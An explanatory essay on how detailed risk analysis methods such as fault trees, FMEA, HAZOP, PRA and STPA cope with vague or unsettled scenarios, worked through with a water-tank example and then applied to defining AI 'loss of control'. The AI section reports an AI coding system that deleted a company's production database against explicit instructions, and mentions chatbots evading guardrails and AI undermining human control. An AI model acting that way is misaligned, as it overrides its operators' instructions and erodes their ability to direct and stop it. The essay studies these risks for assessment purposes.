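# Applying detailed risk analysis methods to vague or partly specified future scenarios

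## What detailed risk analysis methods need to know about a system

Detailed risk analysis methods break a system into parts to work out how it can fail, how likely each failure is and how much harm would follow. The result is often a probability. Engineers developed these methods for missiles, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and spacecraft, which all come with drawings, parts lists and operating manuals. People now want the same analysis for an air traffic system that exists only as a plan, a nuclear waste store thousands of years from now, a terrorist attack that nobody has yet planned, and AI systems whose abilities change with each release. The documentation for these cases is vague, incomplete or goes out of date during the analysis.

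A detailed risk analysis starts from a system description, which is a written account of the system's parts, functions, connections and intended behaviour. Each method uses a different portion of this description.

*An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* (Andrews and Lunt) dates fault trees to the early 1960s, when an engineer named Watson at Bell Telephone Labs came up with the idea for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a calculation early in the Apollo project put the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back so low that NASA dropped quantitative risk work until the Challenger accident of 1986. The nuclear industry adopted probabilistic methods after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

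### Risk as a set of triplets

Much of the quantitative work rests on a definition from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? One answer to all three is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ). Here sᵢ describes a scenario, meaning a course of events that leads from a starting state to an outcome, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole list:

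R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula "probability times consequence" because it gives the same result for a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million dollars and a certain loss of a thousand dollars, which few people would call the same risk. They instead keep the list of scenarios, sort it by damage and add up the probabilities, starting from the worst scenario. The resulting risk curve shows, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. If a scenario's frequency is uncertain, a spread of values replaces the single pᵢ.

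Each entry in the list is a category of events. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many sizes. The categories must not overlap, or the analyst will count the same event twice. The list should also be complete, at least for the scenarios that matter.

In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) put S₀, the scenario in which everything goes as planned, at the top of the list of scenarios. He advised starting any risk assessment by writing a very clear description of S₀. Every risk scenario is then a departure from S₀ that begins with an initiating event, such as a part breaking, and runs to an end state. It follows, though Kaplan did not dwell on it, that an analyst cannot tell a departure from normal running if nobody can write S₀ down.

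The definition is also used well beyond reactors. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI and divide the work into building the scenarios and estimating them. They argue that neither half is much use to a decision-maker without the other.

### A water tank

A small system can show how the methods work. A tank takes water from the mains through an inlet valve, and a float closes the valve when the tank is full. If the valve sticks open, the water rises to a level sensor, which sets off an alarm. An operator hears the alarm and shuts a hand tap on the mains pipe. In S₀, the tank fills, the valve closes and the operator has nothing to do. The unwanted event is an overflow.

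At any one filling, the valve sticks open with probability 0.01. The sensor fails to set off the alarm with probability 0.02, and the operator misses a sounding alarm with probability 0.10. The alarm bell and the hand tap always work.

Anyone choosing a method for such a system can consult IEC 31010, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2019), which also writes the standards for several individual methods. IEC 31010 summarises a range of techniques and gives guidance on selecting among them. BSI, the British standards body, cautions that it makes no recommendation about how well any technique works in a given case. The analyst has to judge that, and the answer depends largely on what information is available at the start.

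### Fault trees

A fault tree works back from an unwanted event, called the top event, to the combinations of failures that cause it. Before drawing the tree, the analyst defines the top event, sets the boundary of the system and chooses the level of detail. The analyst then works in small steps, writing down for each event only the immediate causes that are together necessary and sufficient for it. Stamatelatos and colleagues use the example of a dry kitchen tap. Its immediate cause is either a blockage in the tap or a lack of water reaching it. A burst main down the street is a more remote cause, which the analyst reaches only by moving back up the pipe one step at a time.

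The tank overflows only if the valve sticks open AND nobody stops the flow. Nobody stops the flow if the sensor fails OR the operator misses the alarm. The whole tree is therefore one AND gate and one OR gate. It has two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the top event: valve and sensor, or valve and operator.

If the three failures are independent, the calculation takes one line. Both safeguards work with probability 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882, so at least one of them fails with probability 0.118, and

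P(overflow) = 0.01 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.90) = 0.00118

or about one filling in 850. The cut sets lead to the same place. Valve and sensor fail together with probability 0.0002, valve and operator with probability 0.001. The sum is 0.0012, and subtracting the 0.00002 for the case in which all three fail, which the sum counts twice, gives 0.00118 again. In large trees analysts usually skip the subtraction. Andrews and Lunt point out that a tree with 100,000 cut sets already has five billion pairs to correct for, while the plain sum gives an upper bound that is close enough when the probabilities are small.

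The cut sets also show where an improvement would help. A perfect sensor would only reduce the figure to 0.00100, while an operator who missed half as many alarms would reduce it to 0.00069.

For this calculation, the analyst needed a precise top event, a list of parts with the ways each can fail, and the connections between them. The connections are easy to overlook, but they can greatly change the result. Suppose the tank has the same parts with the same failure probabilities, but the level sensor both sets off the alarm and signals the valve to close. A failed sensor now leaves the valve open and the operator unwarned, which is enough to cause an overflow. The probability of an overflow becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.02098, almost eighteen times the earlier figure.

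Stamatelatos and colleagues call a fault tree a snapshot of a system in one configuration at one time, covering only the faults that the analyst considers realistic. Andrews and Lunt write that no set of rules guarantees that a tree has the right logic, and that the engineer must understand the system thoroughly before drawing one.

### Event trees

An event tree runs the other way. It begins with a starting event and works forward through the success or failure of each safeguard, splitting at every one. If the tank's valve has stuck open, the tree has three ends:

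| What happens after the valve sticks open | Calculation | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor works, operator answers | 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.90 | 0.00882 | No overflow |
| Sensor works, operator misses the alarm | 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.10 | 0.00098 | Overflow with the alarm sounding |
| Sensor fails | 0.01 × 0.02 | 0.00020 | Silent overflow |

The two overflows add up to 0.00118, as they should. The event tree lists them separately, and they may cause different amounts of damage. If the alarm rings, somebody will probably come within the hour, but a silent overflow at dusk can run until morning. Each row is one of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets once it has a figure for the damage.

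An analyst needs at least a starting event and a list of the safeguards in the order they act. To get a numerical answer, the analyst also needs a probability at each split, conditional on everything earlier in the path. The 0.10 for the operator, for example, must be the chance of missing an alarm when the valve sticks. If valves stick mostly on cold nights, when the operator is at home, a figure from the day shift doesn't apply. The starting event can't come from the tree itself, so someone must already have thought of a stuck valve.

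### FMEA

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists in a table how each part or function can fail and the effects of each failure. The analyst goes through the parts list one by one.

| Part | How it fails | What follows if everything else works |
|---|---|---|
| Inlet valve | Sticks open | Water reaches the sensor, the alarm sounds, the operator shuts the tap |
| Inlet valve | Sticks closed | The tank runs dry |
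| Level sensor | Gives no signal at high water | Nothing, as long as the valve closes |
| Level sensor | Gives a signal at low water | The operator shuts off a supply that was working |
| Operator | Misses the alarm | Nothing, as long as the valve closes |

No row of the table ends in an overflow, because FMEA covers failures one at a time and the tank overflows only when two coincide. The table does show that a stuck valve can also empty the tank, which the fault tree for overflow does not include.

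A detailed risk analysis needs a list of the system's parts and the ways each can fail, because the effect on the system depends on how a part fails. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of two amplifiers wired in parallel, each with a failure probability of 0.001. In 90% of failures, the amplifier fails "open" and the other keeps working. In 5%, it shorts and takes the system down. The remaining 5% is a mix of other modes, which they conservatively count as critical too. Counting only the critical modes gives a system failure probability of 0.0002. An analyst who knew the failure rate but not the failure modes, and so counted every failure as critical, would get 0.002, which is ten times too high.

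### HAZOP

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team divides the design into parts, states what each part is for, and applies a fixed set of guide words to find deviations from that intent. The basic guide words are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", while "early", "late", "before" and "after" cover timing. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation that makes sense.

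The intent of the tank's inlet pipe is to carry clean water from the mains until the tank is full and then stop. "No" flow would leave the tank dry. "More" flow might come from a surge in mains pressure, which would fill the tank before the operator could reach the tap. "Reverse" flow could occur if mains pressure dropped and water ran back out of the tank into the drinking supply. "As well as" could mean rust or sediment arriving with the water. The last two are not in the fault tree because they have nothing to do with overflowing.

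A hazard and operability (HAZOP) study depends on the system's stated intent. The international standard for the method is IEC 61882, whose first edition appeared in Britain as BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001). It requires an accurate and complete design representation before the examination, and activities and operations "which do not appear on the representation are not considered". It recommends doing the study just before the design is frozen, when there is enough detail to answer the team's questions and still time to make changes. At the concept stage the necessary documents do not exist, so the standard refers readers to other methods, including some that have since been designed for that stage. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the edition now in force, revised the terminology and improved a worked example, but still has a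 section on design representation.

BSI notes that most written design intents cover only basic functions under normal conditions. They rarely include vibration, water hammer or voltage surges, and they do not specifically list corrosion or ageing, so even a team with good drawings has to raise these itself.

### PRA

Probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, combines event trees, fault trees and failure rates into an estimate of risk. Event trees and fault trees are the principal modelling tools in *Modeling Plant and System Response*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lecture. The analyst lists the starting events, draws an event tree for each, and builds a fault tree for any safeguard too complicated to have its own failure record. In a fuller study of the tank, "sensor fails" would become a small fault tree with branches for the probe, the wiring and the power supply. By contrast, a PRA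 for the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees, according to Stamatelatos and colleagues.

The result is a set of triplets, each giving a scenario, its frequency and its consequence. If the tank fills 300 times a year, it overflows with the alarm sounding about 0.29 times a year and without the alarm about 0.06 times a year. If the water runs for one hour when the alarm sounds and ten hours when it doesn't, the silent overflows account for about two thirds of the spilled water, even though they happen about a fifth as often.

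PRA makes the heaviest demands of all these methods, since it takes everything that its trees take and adds failure rates. A failure rate also carries facts about how people run the system. A sensor that breaks without any sign stays broken until somebody tests it. Andrews and Lunt give the average probability of finding such a part broken as

Q = 1 − (1 − e^(−λθ)) / (λθ)

where λ is the failure rate and θ the time between tests. A sensor that fails 0.04 times a year and gets a test every year has Q just under 0.02, the figure in the example. If the tests slip to once in five years, Q rises to 0.094 and the overflow probability to 0.00184. The hardware is the same, and the maintenance schedule has turned out to be part of the system description.

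*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the traditional procedure with a power grid. Analysts diagram the generators, lines, transformers and breakers, work out how they connect, and combine their known failure rates. The paper notes that modern neural networks can't be broken down into components like these, and in its own framework assessors estimate broad bands of likelihood instead of exact probabilities.

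### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback in a model of who controls what. It comes from a criticism of older methods, which Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out in their STPA handbook. They argue that fault trees, event trees, FMEA and HAZOP all break a system into pieces or chains of events, and so assume that the pieces behave the same in isolation as they do together. They accept that this assumption was accurate enough for older electromechanical machines, but think it fails for systems full of software.

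One example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected contact with the ground. Engineers could have expected the legs to produce false signals when they unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software treated the signals as a landing and stopped the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors, software and engines all worked as designed, so an analyst checking each part for failures would have found none.

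An STPA study begins with the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss under bad conditions, such as water standing above the rim of the tank. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows each controller, the commands it can give and the feedback it receives. The tank has two controllers. The float opens and closes the valve according to the water level. The operator can shut the tap but learns about the level only from the alarm. For every command, the analyst considers what happens if it is absent, comes when it should not, comes too early or too late, stops too soon or lasts too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe command could come about.

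STPA's "too late" category reveals a failure that the fault tree missed. If the alarm sounds two minutes before the water reaches the rim and the operator needs four minutes to walk to the tap, the tank overflows even though the sensor works and the operator responds at once. The fault tree counted this case as a success because its only entry for the operator was "misses the alarm". STPA also shows that the operator receives no signal when the level is normal, and so cannot tell whether the level is normal or the sensor is broken.

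STPA needs a map of controllers, commands and feedback, which an analyst can outline well before there is a parts list. It needs no failure rates and gives no probability. Leveson and Thomas report in their handbook that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson created STPA, and the handbook cites workshop presentations for these comparisons without giving their data, so the claim carries less weight than the worked accident examples.

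### An inlet missing from the drawing

Now suppose a builder ran a second pipe into the tank to collect rainwater from the roof, and nobody updated the drawing. The new pipe has its own float valve, which also sticks open with probability 0.01.

If the operator's tap shuts off both pipes, an overflow requires at least one valve to stick and the safeguards to fail. The chance that at least one valve sticks is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, so the overflow probability is 0.0199 × 0.118 = 0.00235, twice the calculated figure. If the tap closes only the mains, as described, the operator can do nothing about the rainwater, and the overflow probability is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00118 = 0.0112, more than nine times the calculated figure. The analyst who calculated 0.00118 drew the gates correctly, used sound data and made no arithmetic errors, so checking the work against the drawing would only confirm the figure.

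The same omission affects each method at the point where it takes its input:

| Method | Least the analyst must have | Effect of the missing inlet |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | A defined unwanted event, parts with their failure modes, connections; failure probabilities for a numerical result | The tree lacks a branch and the probability is too low |
| Event tree | A starting event and the safeguards in order | Nobody draws the tree that starts with the second valve |
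| FMEA | A parts list with the ways each part fails | The table lacks a row |
| HAZOP | A design representation with a stated intent for each part | The team never applies a guide word to the pipe |
| PRA | Starting events, their trees, failure rates | The total leaves out a whole group of sequences |
| STPA | Losses to avoid and a map of controllers, commands and feedback | The map lacks a controller, though the hazard "water above the rim" may lead someone to ask what else fills the tank |

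Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the large American reactor analysis of 1975, raised this objection. They argued that any list of scenarios is finite and that the danger lies in what it leaves out. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category, "other", for every scenario nobody has thought of. They estimate its probability from evidence, as they do for any other category. The evidence is that no such scenario has happened so far, since one that had would already be listed separately. They use Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to turn that record into a number.

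We can assume that, before the tank is first filled, every frequency of "other" overflows, from never to always, is equally likely. After n fillings without such an overflow, Bayes' theorem then gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) for one at the next filling. After a thousand such fillings the probability is about 0.001, so the allowance for the unknown is still nearly as large as the whole calculated risk of 0.00118. For a tank that has never been filled, the formula gives 1/2, which comes entirely from the starting assumption.

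## Vague, incomplete and unsettled scenarios, and where each method stops

In the missing-inlet example, the analyst had a drawing. Suppose instead that the tank does not exist yet, and the only document is one sentence in a council plan: "the town will have some automatic water storage". A councillor asks how likely the storage is to go wrong. The analyst cannot answer, for three separate reasons.

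A scenario is vague when its terms leave it unclear which outcomes count as the scenario happening. The question is vague because "go wrong" could mean an overflow, an empty tank or brown water from the taps. Surveying the site or testing a sensor won't show which of these the councillor meant, so somebody has to choose a more precise definition.

Suppose the councillor means an overflow, and the town has already ordered a tank whose drawings the analyst has not seen. The scenario's terms are now clear, but it is incomplete because the description lacks parts that the method needs. More information would complete it, and the analyst knows to ask the supplier for the drawings.

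A risk analysis has no fixed target if the system, its use or the point of attack is not settled when the analysis is done. Nothing available today solves this problem. If the town has not yet chosen between a roof tank and a covered reservoir, for example, there are no drawings to ask for. The same difficulty arises when a saboteur picks an entry point only after seeing the fences.

Vague, incomplete and unsettled scenarios differ in what a person could answer after reading every existing document and speaking to everyone involved. If the person still couldn't say whether a given outcome counts, the scenario is vague. If they could supply the missing part, it is incomplete. If they understood the question perfectly but nobody had yet made the decision that would answer it, the scenario is unsettled and has no fixed target.

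Most real cases have all three problems at once. It makes sense to deal with vagueness first, because nobody knows which information is missing until the outcome is defined. Otherwise, an analyst may spend a month on sensor data and then learn that the councillor was worried about drought, which needs different data.

### How far each method gets with one sentence

| Method | What the council's sentence supplies | Where the analyst has to stop |
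|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | No definite unwanted event | At the top event. If the council settles on "overflow", the analyst can add "water keeps coming in when the store is full" and then runs out of parts |
| Event tree | A possible starting event, such as "filling does not stop" | At the list of safeguards |
| FMEA | Two functions, storing water and filling without help | After a few rows about functions, with little to write under "what follows" |
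| HAZOP | One very broad intent | Before the first meeting, for lack of a design representation |
| PRA | Whatever its trees have | At the first event tree, with no failure rates either |
| STPA | Losses, hazards and the word "automatic", which implies a controller | At the control structure, since nobody has decided what the controller senses, whom it alerts or who can overrule it |

STPA gets furthest because it starts with the losses, and the residents can name those, such as flooded cellars and dry taps, without knowing anything about the tank. But "the store must not overflow" applies to any water store, so the council has learned little about its own.

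### "Loss of control" of AI

Loss of control commonly refers to the worry that people will become unable to direct or stop AI systems. It is also a term in regulation. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk, and those who sign the European Union's code of practice agree to do so. The published definitions differ so much that some past events count as loss of control under some definitions but not others.

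*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) describes one such event. An AI coding system wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. People regained control easily, which raises the question of whether this was a loss of control.

The case counted as loss of control under a literal reading of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code of practice that covers the danger that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It also counted under a bill from the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal, whose definition includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) excludes it by reserving the term for cases in which regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible".

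The choice of definition can decide the result before any analysis starts. If someone asks for the probability of at least one loss of control by 2030, the answer under the literal European wording is 1, because such an event has already happened. Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026* wording, the question is open. Two analysts could agree on every fact about AI and still answer differently because they use different definitions, so the scenario's first problem is vagueness, and incompleteness comes second.

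Stix and colleagues argue against reading the European text so broadly. The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and a deleted database hardly does. One of the code's opening recitals supports their reading, since it says that doubts about the list of risks should be resolved by considering the probability and severity of harm. Their reading is probably better, but an analyst still has to interpret a legal text before starting the analysis.

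Other recent writers deliberately use "loss of control" broadly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines it as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails is technically loss of control, and quotes an AI policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date".

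The definitions also disagree on narrower points:

- **Whether recovery is possible.** The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues noted that this left it unclear whether a very expensive recovery would count. The 2026 wording includes such cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it because it limits the term to catastrophic risks, and then builds its own categories on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".
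- **Whether people can lose control by giving it away.** *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both AI systems that undermine human control and people who passively cede it. The loss-of-control section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* deals only with the active kind.
- **Whether it is a harm or a step towards one.** Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, found writers who treat losing control as harmful in itself and others who treat it as a dangerous state that may lead to harm. STPA keeps separate lists of losses and hazards, so an analyst has to settle this on the first page.
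- **What control is.** Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even long discussions of the subject rarely say. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view it comes in degrees, one group can lose it while another keeps it, and the potential for losing it through AI has existed for a long time.

Older industries offer no ready-made definition of the term. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation it can mean a departure from the intended flight path or a remote pilot being unable to command a drone, and in the nuclear sector it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

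Defining loss of control removes only part of the difficulty. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 of the 40 described their outcome in enough detail for the team to estimate the economic damage. The other 28 were clear enough to count as loss of control but incomplete, because they lacked the detail needed for an estimate.

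Stix and colleagues derived three grades of loss of control from the 12 scenarios. "Deviation" covers harm that is limited and easy to contain, below a threshold of about $1.4 billion that they adapted from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control is severe but possible to contain, and "Strict" loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as in extinction. Eight scenarios were Bounded, four were Strict and none was a Deviation. They infer that writers who speak of loss of control don't mean minor incidents. That may be right, but people who write scenarios about advanced AI tend to choose dramatic ones, so the absence of small incidents is weak evidence about what the term means.

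The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists different kinds of gaps in the evidence. One is a lack of detailed threat modelling, meaning step-by-step accounts of how the harm would come about, which researchers could write now. Another is uncertainty about how the abilities and tendencies of present systems will carry over to later ones. More reading cannot fill that gap, because the later systems do not exist and no one has decided where people will use them or what they will be allowed to do.

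### Events nobody has thought of

Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations in which people can list the possible events but cannot give them probabilities. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that advanced AI is a harder case because nobody can list all the possible events.

They compare it with medicine. When a company tests a new drug, the only open question may be how often it will damage the liver. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like, how to detect it and what happens to the patient. Medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems needed to count side effects, and AI has little of this so far.

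The problem extends to the mathematics. An analyst assigns probabilities to an event space, the set of possible outcomes. In the standard theory, the events must not overlap, and somebody must be able to describe them well enough to tell them apart. Nobody can do that for an event no one has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues add that some probability theorists, such as Bruno de Finetti, do not accept this starting point, so the objection is strong but open to dispute.

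They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. None of the earlier remedies works on an unimagined event. Analysts can't define it more precisely or request a document about it, and waiting helps only if the event happens or somebody thinks of it. A town that can't choose between a roof tank and a reservoir has an easier problem, because it can list both options.

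Kaplan and Garrick's category "other" is an attempt to cover such events, and it does put a number on how often they happen. It does not say how bad they are. In a simple insurance model that Carpenter and colleagues use, the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. A long record without accidents limits N but reveals nothing about Z.

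In the tank example, the chance of an unlisted kind of overflow after a thousand quiet fillings was about 0.001. The expected loss per filling is ten cents if that overflow would soak a lawn and cost $100, but $10,000 if it would flood an electricity substation and cost $10 million. The thousand quiet fillings are equally consistent with both, so somebody has to imagine the substation flooding to choose between them. Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure for this that pairs scenario writers with insurance underwriters.

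### Reasons for rejecting component-based methods

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied AI companies that use their own AI agents to write code. They define loss of control narrowly, as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt AI's changes to the company's code, infrastructure, testing or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. Words such as "reliably" and "serious" still need thresholds, but the definition excludes misbehaving chatbots and the slow decline of human influence over society.

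They then went through the standard methods and set most of them aside:

| Method | Their reason for setting it aside |
|---|---|
| Fault trees, event trees and bow-ties | They trace accidents to the failure of individual parts, miss dangers that arise from interactions, and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have |
| HAZOP | It assumes well-defined stages with a clear design intent, and does not suit a situation with an adversary |
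| FMEA | It catalogues how single components fail, and is less suited to risks that emerge from how they interact |
| Quantitative risk modelling | Nobody has an established way to divide loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how AI models tend to behave are too immature to supply figures |

A bow-tie is a diagram with an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and safeguards on the lines between them.

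More material is available for quantitative modelling of cyberattacks by criminals who use AI. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, supplies the steps, and decades of records on real attackers give some basis for the numbers.

Only some of these objections arise because the scenario is poorly described. HAZOP lacks a stated intent, and the quantitative model lacks data. The objection that fault trees and FMEA miss interactions would still hold if the company published every document it has, so better information would not persuade Carlucci and colleagues to use fault trees. Leveson and Thomas make the same criticism of these methods in general, and they apply it to spacecraft with complete specifications.

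Barrett and colleagues add a reason specific to AI. Traditional hazard analysis has done well with systems that mostly behave predictably, do not learn and have fixed, explicitly programmed objectives. AI systems may meet none of these conditions. An FMEA table for a system that keeps gaining abilities would need new rows after the analyst had finished it.

Some methods depend on a triggering event more than others. An event tree cannot start without one. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because it may be hard to say when control was lost, especially in advance. A fault tree, however, works backward from the outcome. An analyst could put "reviewers no longer catch harmful changes" at the top and look for causes without saying when the trouble began, although the tree would still handle interactions poorly.

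Carlucci and colleagues support their choice by citing *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), but that review is less negative. Koessler and Schuett leave out most techniques that engineers developed for hardware reliability. They also think fault trees and event trees may be too simplistic on their own, because these reduce complicated causes to a linear sequence of yes-or-no events. But they recommend bow-ties, which they say involve both kinds of tree, because bow-ties are simple and focus on safeguards. They label STPA "encouraged", which seems to be a weaker endorsement.

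Fault trees and event trees can be drawn for a takeover by a superintelligent AI, as Barrett and Baum did in 2017. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists bow-ties, PRA and STPA among its example methods for general-purpose AI, but warns that not all of them will suit every developer.

### The case against using detailed methods at all

A more general objection would apply to any detailed method, including STPA. It has four steps:

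1. The output of a detailed method follows from the system description.
2. A vague scenario supplies no adequate description.
3. Whatever the analyst adds to fill the gap is invention.
4. So the output reports the invention.

Even a study that favours STPA gives good support for step 1. In *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA*, Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues (2014) applied the method to a car system that warns the driver of an obstacle and then brakes by itself. They found 14 commands or signals that could go wrong and 22 resulting hazards, 16 of them catastrophic. The analysts had at most five years' experience in the field and finished in about three weeks, alongside other duties. But they started from a detailed diagram of the system and concluded that the quality of the results depends directly on the quality of that diagram.

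Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. The output therefore depends on the analyst's judgement as well as the description. This corrects step 1, but it gives no reason to reject the conclusion.

Step 2 depends on the meaning of "adequate". Sulaman and colleagues write that fault trees, event trees, FMEA and HAZOP require detailed design specifications. They cite two earlier studies of STPA, one on a spacecraft for bringing crews home, which concluded that engineers could identify safety requirements before the detailed design existed. A coarse description of the spacecraft was enough, but it was incomplete rather than vague, because everyone involved knew what the spacecraft was for and what would count as an accident.

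This suggests that an analyst can get round step 2 by choosing a definition, which turns a vague scenario into an incomplete one that some methods can handle. Carlucci and colleagues did this, and found the lack of detail in public documents less of a problem for their methods than they had feared. However, the results apply only to the chosen definition. For example, a government can't learn much about society's slowly growing dependence on AI from a study of AI agents inside a software company, even though both are called "loss of control".

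Step 3 is the weakest because some additions are less arbitrary than others. Any water store has a limited volume and at least one inlet. If it fills automatically, something must start and stop the flow. These details are not in the council's sentence, but adding them is not invention.

Carlucci and colleagues label each element of their model as stated in the sources, implied by them or absent. For example, a command to a system implies some channel through which the person giving it learns what happened. They leave absent elements of company governance blank and report the blank as a finding, except for practices so common in the industry that their omission from the sources would not suggest their absence. They assume that these practices exist, but still leave open who runs and checks them.

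Stix and colleagues made much looser additions when they charted their 12 scenarios. Where a scenario's location was unclear, they assumed the United States. They also had too little detail to measure persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop, so they used the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity. Every point therefore lies on a diagonal, and the chart cannot show that a disaster was huge but brief. Stix and colleagues state these choices openly and call the chart experimental, but a reader who saw only the picture might think they had found that severity and persistence rise together.

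This objection is most serious when the output is a probability. The tank's overflow figure of 0.00118 was the 0.01 chance of a stuck valve multiplied by the 0.118 chance that the safeguards fail. If nobody has chosen a valve, the analyst might guess anything from 0.001 to 0.1, and the result would range from 0.000118 to 0.0118. That result is only the analyst's guess multiplied by 0.118, which is itself based on guesses. Carlucci and colleagues decline to give likelihoods for this reason, writing that estimates from public sources alone would create "a false impression of quantitative grounding".

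An invented design can still be useful if everyone knows it is invented. Suppose the analyst shows the council a sketch in which an operator hears an alarm and walks to the tap. A councillor may reply that the town has nobody on duty at night, a fact that was missing from the plan and that the council might not have mentioned without seeing the sketch.

A 2022 forum post, *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem*, applies engineering safety tools to AI and collects the questions they raise. Its author, who had some familiarity with safety work in oil and gas, warns that the tools suit "concrete bounded engineering problems" and may distract people from the hard part of AI safety. A bow-tie diagram raises the question of whether a dangerous model has an off switch and how likely the switch is to work. Change management, the review a plant carries out before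 it alters its equipment, raises the question of whether new training data will bring in hazards absent from the old data.

The author concedes that the exercise may raise more questions than answers, and that most of the questions are common sense. This is a serious limitation, because people might have asked them without a diagram. The exercise is more useful when a question identifies a specific gap and someone who could fill it. Carlucci and colleagues aim for this by turning each requirement they could not check from outside into a request for a specific disclosure from the developer. In the town's case, one such question is "who can shut off the water at three in the morning?", which the council can answer before anyone has designed a tank.

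## Analysing an early concept instead of a finished design

Before a large system has drawings, its planners usually write a concept of operations, a plain-language document about how people will use the system and who will do what. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) lists the usual contents of such a document as the system's goals, the policies and constraints on it, and the organisations that take part and how they interact. The document contains little design detail and no engineering requirements, and it rests on many unwritten assumptions. It is therefore incomplete, and also partly unsettled because the planners have yet to make most of the decisions.

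Analysts have good reason to start this early. Fleming and Leveson cite a 1984 estimate from the American defence sector that 70–80% of the decisions affecting safety are made during early concept work. They argue that safety is seen as expensive because engineers turn to it late, when the only choices left are backup equipment and wide design margins. The estimate is old and rough, but the reasoning is easy to accept. For example, moving the town's water store away from an electricity substation costs almost nothing while both exist only on a map.

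### Preliminary hazard analysis

The traditional method for this stage is preliminary hazard analysis. A team lists the hazards it wants to avoid and records the possible causes of each one, its effects, a rating and any recommendations. The rating usually combines an estimated likelihood with the worst consequence, often on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. For the town's water store, one row might look like this:

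| Hazard | Causes | Effects | Likelihood | Severity | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water rises above the rim | Equipment failure, software fault, human error | Flooded cellars | Occasional | Serious | Test the equipment and train the staff |

Every entry is reasonable, but the causes and the recommendation would apply equally well to a swimming pool. Fleming and Leveson complain that a team without a design can only name generic causes like these. Their example is a preliminary analysis of a new American air traffic system, which listed "Human error" as one cause and "Design flaw, coding error, software OS problem" as another. Hardware, software or people cause every hazard, so a designer learns nothing from such an entry about what to change. The results are also little help in choosing between designs, because the causes in the row could be the same whether the town chose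 a float valve or a computer-controlled pump.

A defender of the method can reply that the ratings in a preliminary analysis are meant only to guide attention, not to explain accidents. They let a team with limited time look first at the hazards that could kill someone and leave the causes for later work.

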